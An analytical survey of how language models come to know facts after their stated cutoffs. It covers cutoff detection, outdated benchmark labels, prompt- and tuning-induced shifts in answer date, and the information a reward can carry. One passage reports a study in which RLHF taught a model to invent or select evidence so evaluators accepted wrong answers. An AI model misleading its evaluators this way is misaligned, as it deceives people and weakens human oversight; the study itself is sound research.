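Some finished models judge claims from after their stated cutoff more accurately than earlier claims. Saju and colleagues tested five models on 61,514 claims that professional fact-checkers had judged, in 30 languages and dated from 2007 to 2024. The models could label each claim true or false, or say they could reach no verdict. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right on 66.05% of the claims from before its cutoff and 79.75% of those from after it. For GPT-4o, the figures were 72.57% and 80.45%.

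Saju and colleagues suggest that later tuning with human feedback may explain part of the difference between closed and open models. A company can keep tuning a closed model after its official cutoff, while developers typically don't change an open model after publishing it. The open model Llama 3.1 70B scored around 55% on claims from both before and after its cutoff. But the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, also an open model, rose from 63.33% to 68.55%, which suggests that the later claims were easier for some reason other than later tuning.

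The way the dataset was built could explain why GPT-3.5 scored higher on claims from after its cutoff. The claims up to 2020 came mostly from an existing collection, and the later ones from a separate feed of fact-checks, so the kinds of claims may differ. GPT-3.5's errors also became 9.8% less likely with each later year in an analysis that covered claims from both before and after its cutoff, so the higher score after the cutoff may be part of a longer trend.

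Refusals make the scores harder to interpret. GPT-4o gave no verdict on 43.02% of all claims, and its overall accuracy was 73.31%. Because these figures add up to more than 100%, the accuracy must cover only the claims it judged. If GPT-4o declined to judge most of the recent claims it found difficult, its accuracy on the rest would rise without any new knowledge. Saju and colleagues also mention that a claim made after the cutoff can concern an older event, and that a model may judge a claim by its wording.

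### Whether the stated cutoffs are right

A model could also answer questions about later events because its pretraining data runs past the stated cutoff. To estimate where a model's knowledge ends, Pęzik and colleagues asked 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, sorted the scores by date, and used an algorithm to find sudden drops.

Only three of the 23 models with a cutoff date from the developer (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Grok 3 and Grok 4) had their last drop in scores in a later month than that cutoff. GPT-3.5 Turbo has a stated cutoff of September 2021, and its scores dropped that month and again in April 2022. This pattern would fit a small amount of data from the months in between, but it doesn't show whether the data came from pretraining or tuning.

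For most of the other models, the last drop came before the stated cutoff. For gpt-oss-120b, it came in September 2023, ten months early. *Dated Data* (2024), which Pęzik and colleagues summarise, offers two reasons for such gaps. Recent copies of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contain a lot of old text, and developers fail to remove many duplicates of older documents. A model may therefore store a recent fact but rarely give it in answers. If tuning made that fact accessible, someone who had relied on ordinary questions to test the model would think the fact was new to it.

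Many models' scores drop twice instead of once. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 out of 2 on news up to February 2023, 0.93 from then to December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such drops may correspond to different stages of training. If so, they could show which facts came from later data. But twelve models from nine developers have their first drop in February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have all ended a stage of training in the same month. A change in the web text available to all of them, or in the test questions, would better explain the shared date.

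This method can also miss facts that a model stores but refuses to give. After their last drops, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95% of the questions and GPT-4o refused 99%. GPT-4o's drop came in late October 2023, the month of its stated cutoff, so the drop may reflect the date after which it was trained to refuse.

### Guesses, system prompts and older knowledge

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes one attempt to get past such a refusal. Asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o replied that there was no public record of a meeting. The researchers then stated in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question, that its knowledge cutoff was November 2023. The model now answered that the two had met on 15 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in San Francisco. This was correct, and the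 meeting had not been announced until 8 November, after the stated cutoff.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* acknowledges that GPT-4o may have guessed, although the example looks like stored knowledge from after the cutoff. News reports had already discussed a possible visit by Xi in October, and the model could have picked the most likely date. Even if it did store the meeting, we can't tell from the answer whether the fact came from pretraining or later tuning. The changed answer does show that a model can go from denying an event to describing it with no change to its weights.

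Sometimes the recent fact is in the system prompt. The same paper cites a report that the prompt for Anthropic's Claude assistant mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025, which came after the model's stated cutoff of November 2024. Someone who asked the assistant about the president could easily think it had learned the answer in training, when the answer was in the prompt. Testing the model without that prompt avoids this mistake.

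Older knowledge can be enough to judge a recent claim. For example, someone with a textbook from 2020 can refute a false claim from 2022 about how vaccines work. In *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023) built LIAR-New, a dataset of 1,957 statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated, nearly all between October 2021 and mid-November 2022. GPT-4 judged them more accurately than RoBERTa-large, an older language model trained on earlier PolitiFact ratings, although almost all of GPT-4's pretraining data predates the statements. Pelrine and colleagues suggest that many of the statements concern older events and facts, and that GPT-4 perhaps made educated guesses about the newer ones.

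They also sorted the statements by whether a reader could check them without more context. They labelled 927 possible to check, 581 hard and 449 impossible, for instance because a statement mentioned "the senator" without a name. GPT-4 did worse on statements with less context, while RoBERTa-large did better. This suggests GPT-4 often relied on the content of a claim, and RoBERTa-large on patterns in the dataset. Such patterns can help because PolitiFact had rated 85% of the statements mostly false or worse.

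A claim's content can be checked with old or new knowledge, so this result does not rule out that GPT-4 had learned some later facts. According to OpenAI's footnote, it could have learned them in either stage of training. To find out, researchers would have to sort the statements by the date of the evidence needed to check them. If GPT-4 did well only on statements that older evidence could settle, researchers would not need to assume that tuning had taught it recent facts.

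## The case that the labels changed, not the model's knowledge

A model's score on a test of facts depends partly on the answer key. If some labels in the key are outdated, a base model and its tuned version could score differently even if they store the same facts, because they tend to answer for different years and the key matches only one of those years.

### Facts that change and labels that don't

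Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, treat a fact as a function of time. Most of their questions ask who holds a position, such as governor of Pennsylvania. They write *a*(*φ*, *t*) for the correct answer to question *φ* at time *t*. The answer stays the same while one person holds the position and changes when a successor takes over:

*a*(*φ*, *t*) = *h*ᵢ when *start*ᵢ ≤ *t* < *end*ᵢ

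Here *h*ᵢ is the *i*-th holder, and the two dates are the start and end of that person's tenure. Elbadry and colleagues say that a fact has drifted for a model if *a*(*φ*, *τ*) ≠ *a*(*φ*, now), where *τ* is the latest date in the model's training data.

Likewise, a label written in an answer key at time *ℓ* is outdated when *a*(*φ*, *ℓ*) ≠ *a*(*φ*, now). The label for a question that names its year, such as who hosted the 2016 Summer Olympics, doesn't become outdated.

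A model's answer can be out of date because the fact changed after its pretraining data ended, or because the model gives an old answer even though the data included a newer one. When Elbadry and colleagues asked the chat version of Llama 2 who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, it named Tom Wolf, whom Josh Shapiro succeeded after the data ended. When they asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it named Thomas Tuchel, who had left in December 2020. The pretraining data probably covered Tuchel's successors, so a different prompt or further tuning might bring out a later name.

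How long a label stays correct depends on the question. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts questions into twelve classes, from those whose answer is expected to change within an hour to those whose answer is never expected to change. The name of the US president changes every few years, while the chemical symbol for gold stays the same. Some questions move between classes, such as who leads the Olympic medal table, which can change several times a day during the Games and not at all between them.

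A model's score can fall by half when only the answer key changes. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, tested two systems trained on 2018 answers. They scored both on 322 questions, once against the answers for 2018 and once against those for 2021, which differed for 157 of the questions. Neither system changed between the two scores. T5, a language model that answered from memory, scored 36.0% with the older key and 17.4% with the newer one. A system that looked up passages before answering fell from 37.9% to 17.1%.

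### How many labels have gone out of date

*When Benchmarks Age* measures the problem in five widely used tests of factual accuracy. The researchers had a language model pick out the time-sensitive questions, those with a checkable answer that can change. In July 2025 they searched the web for the current answer to each. They then asked eight tuned models the questions and had a language model judge which answers stated the same fact.

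For the *i*-th of *n* time-sensitive questions, let *l*ᵢ be the label, *c*ᵢ the current answer and *m*ᵢ the model's answer. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The paper defines three measures:

- The dataset drift score is the share of labels that differ from the current answer: (1/*n*) Σ 1[*l*ᵢ ≠ *c*ᵢ].
- The evaluation misleading rate is the share of questions on which the model gives the current answer and the label marks it wrong: (1/*n*) Σ 1[*m*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ and *m*ᵢ ≠ *l*ᵢ].
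- The temporal alignment gap is the model's accuracy against current answers minus its accuracy against the labels: (1/*n*) Σ (1[*m*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ] − 1[*m*ᵢ = *l*ᵢ]). It is positive when the model agrees more with the present world than with the key.

The table gives the drift scores. The last column is the product of the two before it and shows how much of each whole benchmark would be outdated.

| Benchmark | Time-sensitive share of questions | Drift score | Outdated share of all questions |
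|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.22% | 37.05% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.76% | 63.78% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.19% | 24.19% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.58% | 36.88% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.15% | 28.26% | 3.2% |

One question in SelfAware asks for the country with the most people. The label is China, but India has since overtaken it.

These scores are rough. When people checked 105 of the retrieved answers, they found 89.52% accurate, so some labels may look outdated only because the search returned a wrong answer. The BoolQ score also conflicts with other figures in the paper. GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 77.78% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions. Its answer differed from the label on 17.11% of the questions and matched it on 60.67%, so at least 60.67% of the labels must still be correct and at most about 39% can be outdated. By similar reasoning,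 at least 35% of the labels in Natural Questions must be outdated, which is more than the published 24%. The language model that compared the answers may have been inconsistent.

Even so, time-sensitive questions make up less than a fifth of each benchmark, and many of their labels are still correct. Outdated labels can therefore change a total score on these benchmarks by only a few points. They matter far more in tests made up entirely of facts that change, the kind people use to find out how recent a model's knowledge is.

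Outdated labels can also change which of two models scores higher. On TriviaQA's time-sensitive questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct matched 38.25% of the labels and Ministral-8B-Instruct matched 29.08%. Against the current answers, Ministral led by 37.45% to 34.66%. With only about 250 questions, Ministral's lead is about seven answers, which errors in the search could explain. Llama's loss of its nine-point lead is harder to attribute to chance.

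The eight models differ in pretraining as well as tuning, and the paper includes no base models. It therefore shows that two models can give answers from different years, but not that tuning caused the difference.

### When outdated labels create a gap between two models

If two models give the same answers, they get the same score with any answer key. Outdated labels can therefore create a gap between their scores only if the models answer differently on questions whose correct answers have changed.

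In an invented test of 1,000 questions, 800 have answers that have stayed the same, and a base model and its tuned version each get 480 of these right. The answers to the other 200 have changed since someone wrote the answer key. On these, the base model mostly gives the old answer and the tuned model mostly gives the new one.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to the 800 stable questions | 480 | 480 |
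| Old answers to the 200 changed questions | 120 | 60 |
| New answers to the 200 changed questions | 40 | 100 |
| Score with the old labels | 60% | 54% |
| Score with the new labels | 52% | 58% |

Tuning seems to have lowered the model's score by 6 points under the old labels and raised it by 6 under the new ones. Both the original and tuned models give an answer that was correct at some time to 160 of the 200 changed questions, but they differ in how often they give the older answer rather than the newer one.

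The example also shows that an outdated answer key usually hides an improvement, because old labels lower a model's score when tuning makes its answers more current. Old labels can produce a gain only if tuning moves the model's answers towards the date of the key, which could happen when the tuning data is as old as the test. Zhao and colleagues tuned Llama 2 on questions from Natural Questions and found that its answers moved towards those of 2017, probably because much of the information in that dataset dates from around then. A model tuned this way might do better on an old test while its answers become less current.

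If a tuned model does better on recent facts and the answer key is up to date, outdated labels can't be the cause. A related explanation is that tuning moved the model's answer date closer to the date of the key. The invented scores don't show whether the tuned model learned its 60 extra new answers during tuning or had already stored them. This explanation holds only if tuning can change the answer date without teaching the model the answers.

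### Changing the answer date by tuning

Zhao and colleagues gave an early demonstration that tuning can change a model's answers without teaching it new facts. They tuned Llama 2 to answer questions as of 2022, then checked whether it had simply learned the test answers. The training and test questions came from different Wikipedia pages, and the model improved no more on test questions that resembled the training questions. They also tuned a copy on the same kind of questions with answers from random years, to see whether practice at answering questions was enough. The copy's answers did not become more recent.

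Tuning could also make the answers older. After Zhao and colleagues tuned Llama 2 to give answers from 2010, it scored up to 2.8 times as high as before on matching that year's answers. The tuning data contained 2010 answers only to questions outside the test, so the model must have learned most of its 2010 test answers in pretraining. It was easiest to tune towards 2019, and Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because its pretraining text contained less about the most recent years.

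One of their arguments is weaker. They compared tuning on questions the model could already answer in some of its samples with tuning on popular questions or on all the questions. The first method scored highest, which they take as confirmation that tuning activated stored facts. But the scores on the 13-billion-parameter model they used were 20.5, 19.9 and 19.8, and differences that small are weak evidence.

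For one of the smaller models, with 13 billion parameters, the gain was more than a change of date. In one version of the tuning, the model learned to state the year of its latest knowledge before it answered, which raised its score against whichever year fitted best from 45.5 to 50.2. The tuning probably also made some stored answers easier to retrieve, though these scores can't rule out a little new learning.

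All of this tuning was designed to change the answer date, but ordinary tuning may not change it, as with Tülu 2. In OLMo 2, however, supervised fine-tuning set the year the model names as the current one, and van Adrichem and colleagues found that later post-training barely changed it. If a model's answers follow the year it names, supervised fine-tuning is more likely than the reward step to change them.

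But a model can name one year and behave as if it were another. When van Adrichem and colleagues gave models a different current year in the prompt, the models repeated it for 94.6% of the 351 years tested, but their choice of verb tense implied that year only 1.7% of the time. Tuning on data with shifted years also failed to move the implied year to the target in seven of eight models.

### Changing the answer date with a prompt

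A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so if adding a date to the prompt produces a newer answer, the model either had already stored that answer or guessed it. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tested this on four base models. For 8,746 changes of officeholder between 2010 and 2024, they compared the probabilities each model gave to the previous and the new officeholder.

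When the question had no date, the models favoured the older holder in 53% to 54% of cases. Hossain and colleagues then excluded cases where the newer name stayed improbable even when the question included a date. In 4.1% to 10.3% of the remaining cases, depending on the model, adding a date switched the favoured answer from the older name to the newer one. These models had not gone through post-training, so a base model can store a newer fact and still favour the older one.

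Hossain and colleagues also report that a short date prefix recovered the newer name in 61% to 81% of these conflicting cases. Those rates are high partly because they had selected cases where a dated question helped. They also copied the model's internal activity at one layer from the dated question into the plain one. This switched the answer in 72% to 85% of cases, which is further evidence that the newer name was already stored. But such cases make up less than a fifth of those in which a model preferred the older holder. In many of the others, the model may not have stored the newer name.

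A prompt can also make a model give outdated answers. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested three tuned models by telling them that their knowledge ended at an earlier date. On direct questions, such as who was US president on that date, the models switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time. Each question offered only the older and the newer answer, so the models didn't have to recall the older one unaided.

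The models did much worse when the question didn't ask about the later event itself but the event affected the answer. For example, a model whose knowledge ended in 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics take place in 2020, since it could not know about the pandemic that delayed the Games. The models gave the expected earlier answer to such questions only about 19.2% of the time. Models that reason at length before answering did better, with DeepSeek-R1 at 70% to 72% and OpenAI's o3 at 48% to 53%. A prompt can therefore make a model answer one question as if from an earlier date while later knowledge still influences its answers to others.

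Text supplied with the question can have the same effect as a date. BoolQ pairs each question with a passage, and some passages are old. *When Benchmarks Age* found that, without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers matched current answers more often than the labels, by 2.67 percentage points. With the passages, its answers matched the labels more often, by 12.22 points.

The most recent evidence comes from Vietnam, which reduced its 63 provinces to 34 on 1 July 2025. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked 67 models which province various wards belong to. They counted a model as knowing about the reorganisation if, when the question mentioned it, the model named the new province for at least half of the wards. At least 20 models passed.

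Most of these 20 models still gave the old answer by default. When asked a plain question about an old address, 14 of them gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers. When the question began with "as of" and a recent date, six of the 20 gave only the new province every time. Where the date appeared also mattered. When the current date was in the system prompt instead, and extended reasoning was off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers.

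Some of the old answers may reflect a reasonable reading of the question, since an old address names a district that no longer exists. So Phan and Nguyen also asked about wards by names still in use. DeepSeek's model still gave only the old province for 82% of them, while Claude Opus 5.5 usually gave the new one first. Including a date can also cause mistakes. It lowered accuracy by 18 to 21 points for Moonshot's Kimi-K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 on wards whose province had not changed, because the models placed some of them in a neighbouring province.

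Nearly all of the models that had stored the reform are commercial assistants that have gone through post-training. Ordinary post-training therefore does not reliably make a model give the latest fact it stores. Phan and Nguyen did not compare these assistants with their base models, so post-training may still have made the answers somewhat more or less current.

### What a changed label cannot explain

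A new label changes the score for an answer the model has already given. If a base model answers "Tokyo" and its tuned version answers "Paris", the answer key determines which is marked correct, but it doesn't explain why the tuned model answers "Paris". A change in the date the model answers for can explain this only if the base model stored "Paris" as a possible answer or could guess it.

The Vietnamese results show this limit. Most models without knowledge of the reform kept giving the old province regardless of the prompt, but three gave the new province more often when the question mentioned the reorganisation. MiniMax-M3 rose from 0% to 43%. These answers were probably guesses about which neighbouring province had taken over the old one, because the three models gave the new province only 1% to 8% of the time when the question included just a date.

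Zhang and Choi distinguish questions whose answers change from questions about new events, such as what price Elon Musk agreed to pay for Twitter. That question had no answer before the deal, and the agreed price does not change afterwards. A model that was not trained on text about the deal can't give the price by answering as of a later date.

The news questions that Raghavendra and colleagues wrote are mostly about facts that don't change, such as the most streamed song of 2023, so outdated labels can't explain the tuned model's higher score on them. The OLMo 2 results fit better with the idea that tuning changes which date the model answers for, because those questions are about facts that change and the base models mostly gave real but older answers.

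None of these studies measures how much of any single gain comes from outdated labels and how much from recent facts learned from the tuning data. *When Benchmarks Age* measures the effect of the labels but doesn't compare any model before and after tuning. Zhao and colleagues come closer by comparing Llama 2 before and after tuning and checking that it had not learned the test answers from the tuning data. But they chose that data to avoid teaching new facts, so their experiment can't show how often models learn new facts from ordinary tuning data.

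## How much factual information a reward can carry

An example answer can state a recent fact, but in the reward step the model receives only a score for each answer it writes. How much it can learn about the world from these scores depends mainly on how likely it was to write the correct answer before the step began.

### How a score changes the model

Most reward steps use a **policy gradient** algorithm. The model samples an answer *y* to a question *x*, the answer gets a score *r*(*x*, *y*), and the algorithm changes the model's weights *θ*:

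*θ* ← *θ* + *η* · (*r*(*x*, *y*) − *b*) · ∇ log *π*(*y* | *x*)

Here *π*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to question *x*, and ∇ log *π*(*y* | *x*) is the change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. The step size is *η*. The baseline *b* is often the average score of several answers to the same question, so answers that score above average become more probable and the others less probable.

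Supervised fine-tuning uses almost the same formula, but without the score and with an answer *y* that the model didn't generate. It can therefore raise the probability of a name the model would never have produced, while the reward step can directly raise the probability only of names the model has sampled.

If all the sampled answers get the same score, *r* − *b* is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes this problem for reasoning tasks that a model never solves, and finds that mixing in easier tasks can restart learning. Practice on easy problems can build a method that also works on hard ones. Easier questions would probably help less with isolated facts, because knowing one mayor's name doesn't help a model find another's.

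The same limit applies to refusals. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, points out that a model may never answer "I don't know", in which case a reward cannot encourage that answer. He suggests starting with supervised training on some examples of it.

### Two questions about recent news

Suppose a model's pretraining data ends before a referendum, and it answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time when asked whether the proposal passed. Choosing between two equally likely answers takes one bit of information. A score for either answer supplies that bit, because if "no" is wrong, "yes" must be right. One accurate score is therefore enough in principle to teach the model the result, although training moves in small steps and may need to repeat it.

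Now suppose the question asks for the name of a new mayor, and the model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving the right name. It needs a million samples, on average, to produce the name once, and there is a 37% chance that the name won't appear in the first million. If the developer samples 16 answers per question, only about one group in 62,500 will contain the right name.

Picking out one name from a million equally likely ones takes log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. One comparison gives at most one bit on average, and here it gives far less, because a low score rules out only the name that the model happened to try. *bits per sample*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, gives the formulas. If the model gives the correct answer with probability *p*, seeing that answer in writing provides −log₂ *p* bits. A right-or-wrong score provides at most

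*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits on average. The table applies both formulas.

| Probability of the correct answer | Samples needed, on average, to produce it once | Information in a written answer | Information in a right-or-wrong score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 3.3 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 6.6 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits | 0.00002 bits |

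The scores of a million samples together carry about 20 bits of information about the mayor's name, most of it from the one sample that contains the name.

*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post, describes a test in which a simple network had to memorise one number out of *N*. With the number as a label, the network needed two training episodes whatever the value of *N*. With a right-or-wrong score, it needed 19 episodes when *N* was 10, 129 when *N* was 100 and 599 when *N* was 500. The blogger also tried the test with a language model, but only 3 of 120 runs succeeded, apparently because of poor settings. The results therefore illustrate the argument but don't confirm it for language models.

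### What the penalty allows

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting probabilities, *π*₀, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. With it, the algorithm tries to maximise

average reward − *β* · KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀)

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible probabilities under this objective are

*π*\*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *π*₀(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*)

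So each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If the correct answer to the referendum question gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0, a *β* of 0.1 raises the correct answer's probability from 50% to more than 99.99%.

For the mayor's name, the result depends heavily on *β*. At 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises a probability of one in a million to about 2%. At 0.05, the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million, which raises the same one-in-a-million probability to about 99.8%. The name becomes more likely than all the other answers together once *β* falls below about 0.072. Halving the penalty could therefore turn an answer the model almost never gives into its usual one.

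But this optimum assumes that the algorithm uses every possible answer's score, including those of answers the model has never sampled. Until the mayor's name appears in a sample, its high score has no effect at any value of *β*. One appearance may not be enough either. If each appearance doubled the name's probability, the model would need about two million samples before the name became common. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reward training on facts works poorly when the starting accuracy is close to zero, as on SimpleQA's difficult factual questions.

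### Preference pairs that state the fact

Direct preference optimisation derives from the same formula for the optimum but doesn't need the model to sample the answer. For a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻, it minimises

−log *σ*(*β* log[*π*(*y*⁺ | *x*)/*π*₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − *β* log[*π*(*y*⁻ | *x*)/*π*₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)])

where *σ* is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If *y*⁺ contains the mayor's name, the first update already pushes towards that name, however improbable it was.

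This doesn't guarantee that the model will learn the name. The formula depends only on the gap between the two answers, so training can also widen that gap by making the rejected answer less probable. And if the model wrote both answers, the pair contains only what the model could already produce. Judging whether preference training could have taught a fact requires knowing who or what wrote the pairs.

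A developer can also put a written answer into the reward step. A model's own samples tend to fail on facts it has never seen, so Hou and An (2026), in *From Memorization to Absorption*, add a correct "golden answer" to the samples to ensure that at least one earns a high score. In their tests, this matched supervised fine-tuning on simple recall and clearly beat it on harder questions, such as those that combine several sources. The reward step may therefore be a good way to make a model use a fact that someone has already written down.

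### Estimates of information per answer

The best known estimate for actual training runs comes from *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines. They argue that a policy gradient algorithm gets roughly one bit of information from each scored answer. The size and direction of an update depend on the answer and its score relative to the baseline. The model generated the answer from what it already had, so only the score can add new information about which answers are right. If the relative score can take *B* different values, it carries at most log₂ *B* bits, no matter how many weights the update changes.

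At one bit per answer, a run with about 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 samples for each would provide at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with a correctness reward, sampled about 5.3 million answers, for at most 5.3 million bits. When Thinking Machines ran reward training, changing only a small set of added weights, as few as 3 million for Llama-3.1-8B, worked as well as training all 8 billion. This result is expected if the reward carries little information, but it does not measure how much the models learned.

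These totals are small next to pretraining, but they would be enough for many facts. At 20 bits per name, 5.3 million bits would cover about 265,000 names, and a few hundred recent names would take only a few thousand bits. A reward has trouble teaching recent news because it carries almost no information when the model is very unlikely to give the right answer. If R1-Zero had used all its samples on the question about the mayor, the right name would have come up about five times.

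*sft v rl* (2025), a blog post responding to Thinking Machines, shows that the true limit is lower when a developer samples several answers to one question. If only one answer is correct, the scores for *K* samples carry at most log₂(*K* + 1) bits. R1-Zero sampled 16 answers per question, so each question gave at most 4.1 bits instead of 16. That would reduce the total for the run to about 1.4 million bits.

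In one of the replies collected in the post, Rishabh Agarwal argues that a score confirming a one-in-a-million answer should change the weights more than one confirming a common answer. This fits the calculation above, since the rare success carries about 20 bits when it happens, but the larger change doesn't make that success happen any sooner.

Susan Zhang objects that the one-bit limit applies only when the whole answer gets a single right-or-wrong score. If the model got partial credit for the mayor's first name, and the first name and surname each had a probability of one in a thousand, it could learn the first name and then the surname in about 2,000 samples instead of a million. But partial credit can also mislead the model. In the blogger's toy test, rewarding guesses for being close to the number increased the episodes needed from 19 to 7,004 when *N* was 10, and the network never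 learned the larger cases within the 10,000 episodes allowed.

Finer scores also raise the limit. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calculates that a score from 1 to 10 can carry up to 3.3 bits, a 16-bit number up to 16 bits, and written feedback of 1,024 tokens up to about 17,600 bits. These are maximums, and most of the information in a finer score may concern tone or length. Written feedback can state the mayor's name, but then the model is learning from text again.

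*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that reward training can improve a model substantially in as few as ten steps, which seems incompatible with how little information rewards carry. It proposes that this is possible because every bit of the reward concerns success at the task, while most of the information in ordinary text concerns words that don't matter for the task. The essay still accepts that rewards can't teach anything many bits away from what the model already does, such as a language from scratch.

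This explains gains in skills and habits better than gains in facts. A few bits can train a model to check its work or prefer its latest information, and either habit can improve thousands of answers. The names of two hundred new mayors have little in common, so the model needs separate information for each one. A large gain on unrelated recent facts after a short reward step therefore suggests that the model already gave the right answers fairly often, or that the reward changed a general habit.

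### What a reward model knows about recent events

The calculations so far assume that correct answers get high scores. In RLHF, a reward model assigns the scores. It usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with the same knowledge of the world and the same effective cutoff. It can contain more information if the developer builds it from a newer model, or if labellers' choices indicate which recent answers are right.

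Labellers' choices probably transfer few specific facts. Very few of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model can have been about any one event. General patterns, such as labellers' preference for clear answers, are more useful to a reward model. But the model only has to recognise a correct name, so it may favour "Paris" over "Tokyo" even if the assistant rarely says "Paris". Training on that reward would then make a stored fact easier to retrieve.

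A reward can carry newer facts if the developer connects it to an outside source. *KnowRL* (2025) breaks a model's reasoning into separate claims and checks them against a knowledge base. If someone kept that knowledge base up to date, the scores would contain recent information, but only about claims the model made.

Under the rest of *KnowRL*'s reward, a model can easily learn to refuse instead. A correct final answer earns 2 points, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. A model that is right with probability *p* earns an average of 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 points by answering, which exceeds the 1 point for refusing only when *p* is above two thirds. On the referendum question, the model starts with a one-half chance of being right, so this part of the reward favours refusing at first, even though a single score could have taught it the result.

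Human raters reward the answers that convince them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them, too little time to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens in full.

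Evaluators accepted the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often after it was trained with a reward model based on general human preferences, and 6.0 points more often after training with a reward model built for this task. In both cases the answers were barely more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general reward model and from 41.0% to 65.1% with the task-specific one. The model had learned to invent or select evidence to support its answers.

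This was a reading test with a small model from 2023, so the figures may not apply to current systems or to recall from memory. But labellers who hurriedly judge answers about recent events face a similar difficulty, and the reward step will make whatever answers they find convincing more common.

### Rewarding forecasts of real events

The reward step can most plausibly teach recent facts when the reward comes from the events themselves. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes training in which a model predicts whether something will happen and gets its score once the outcome is known. Developers usually choose events from after the model's cutoff so that it can't remember the answers. The scores therefore contain news that the pretraining text did not.

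A common reward is the negative of the **Brier score**, (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the predicted probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% gets a reward of −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it doesn't, so the outcome can be inferred from the reward. The exception is a forecast of exactly 50%, which gets −0.25 either way. These questions are more like the referendum than the mayor's name, because the model can learn from the reward without first guessing an improbable answer. Ten thousand of them could give a model up to 10,000 bits of information about recent events.

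A reward meant to teach a model to forecast also encourages it to memorise outcomes. If an event had a 60% chance of happening, the best forecast beforehand was 60%. If the event then happened and the model sees the same question again in training, a forecast of 100% earns the most reward. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, warn that models trained for long enough on outcomes may drift towards forecasts of 0% or 100%. Training on each question only once reduces this problem.

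The answer to one training question can reveal the answer to another. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a model that trains on "Who will win the election?" and then on "Who will win the primaries?" The winner of the election will usually have won a primary first, so the first answer nearly settles the second question. More generally, after a model trains on a series of events, its weights contain information about them when it forecasts the next one. Sorting the questions by date prevents later events from revealing earlier ones, but then the model only practises forecasting a short time ahead.

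Lee and colleagues summarise an experiment by Turtel and colleagues, who trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 on about 10,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket. Its average Brier score improved from 0.214 to 0.197, about the level of OpenAI's o1. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The score alone can't show whether the improvement came from better judgement of probabilities, from news learned in training that bears on the test questions, or from both.

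More recent systems also search for evidence. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3.5 model in a single pass over more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions, filtering out search results from after each question's date. The model's calibration improved by 30% to 40%, and its searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per attempt. Afifi and colleagues interpret the drop in searches as a sign that the model learned to handle evidence with more discipline. The model might also have searched less because it had picked up some of the period's news from earlier training questions.

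*AlphaBet* (2026) trains an agent to forecast the same event on several dates and scores each forecast. If the agent learned the outcome from its score on one date, it could use that knowledge on another, so this design needs particular care to separate learning outcomes from learning to forecast.

Searching also weakens the argument that a scored answer carries only about one bit. That limit assumes the model's sampled text contains no outside information about the right answer. A model that has just read a news page may copy the mayor's name into its reasoning, and if the final answer scores well, the update makes the copied name more probable too. The fact then comes from the page, and the reward only makes the model more likely to repeat it. The limit still holds for a model that answers without searching or receiving other new text in its prompt.

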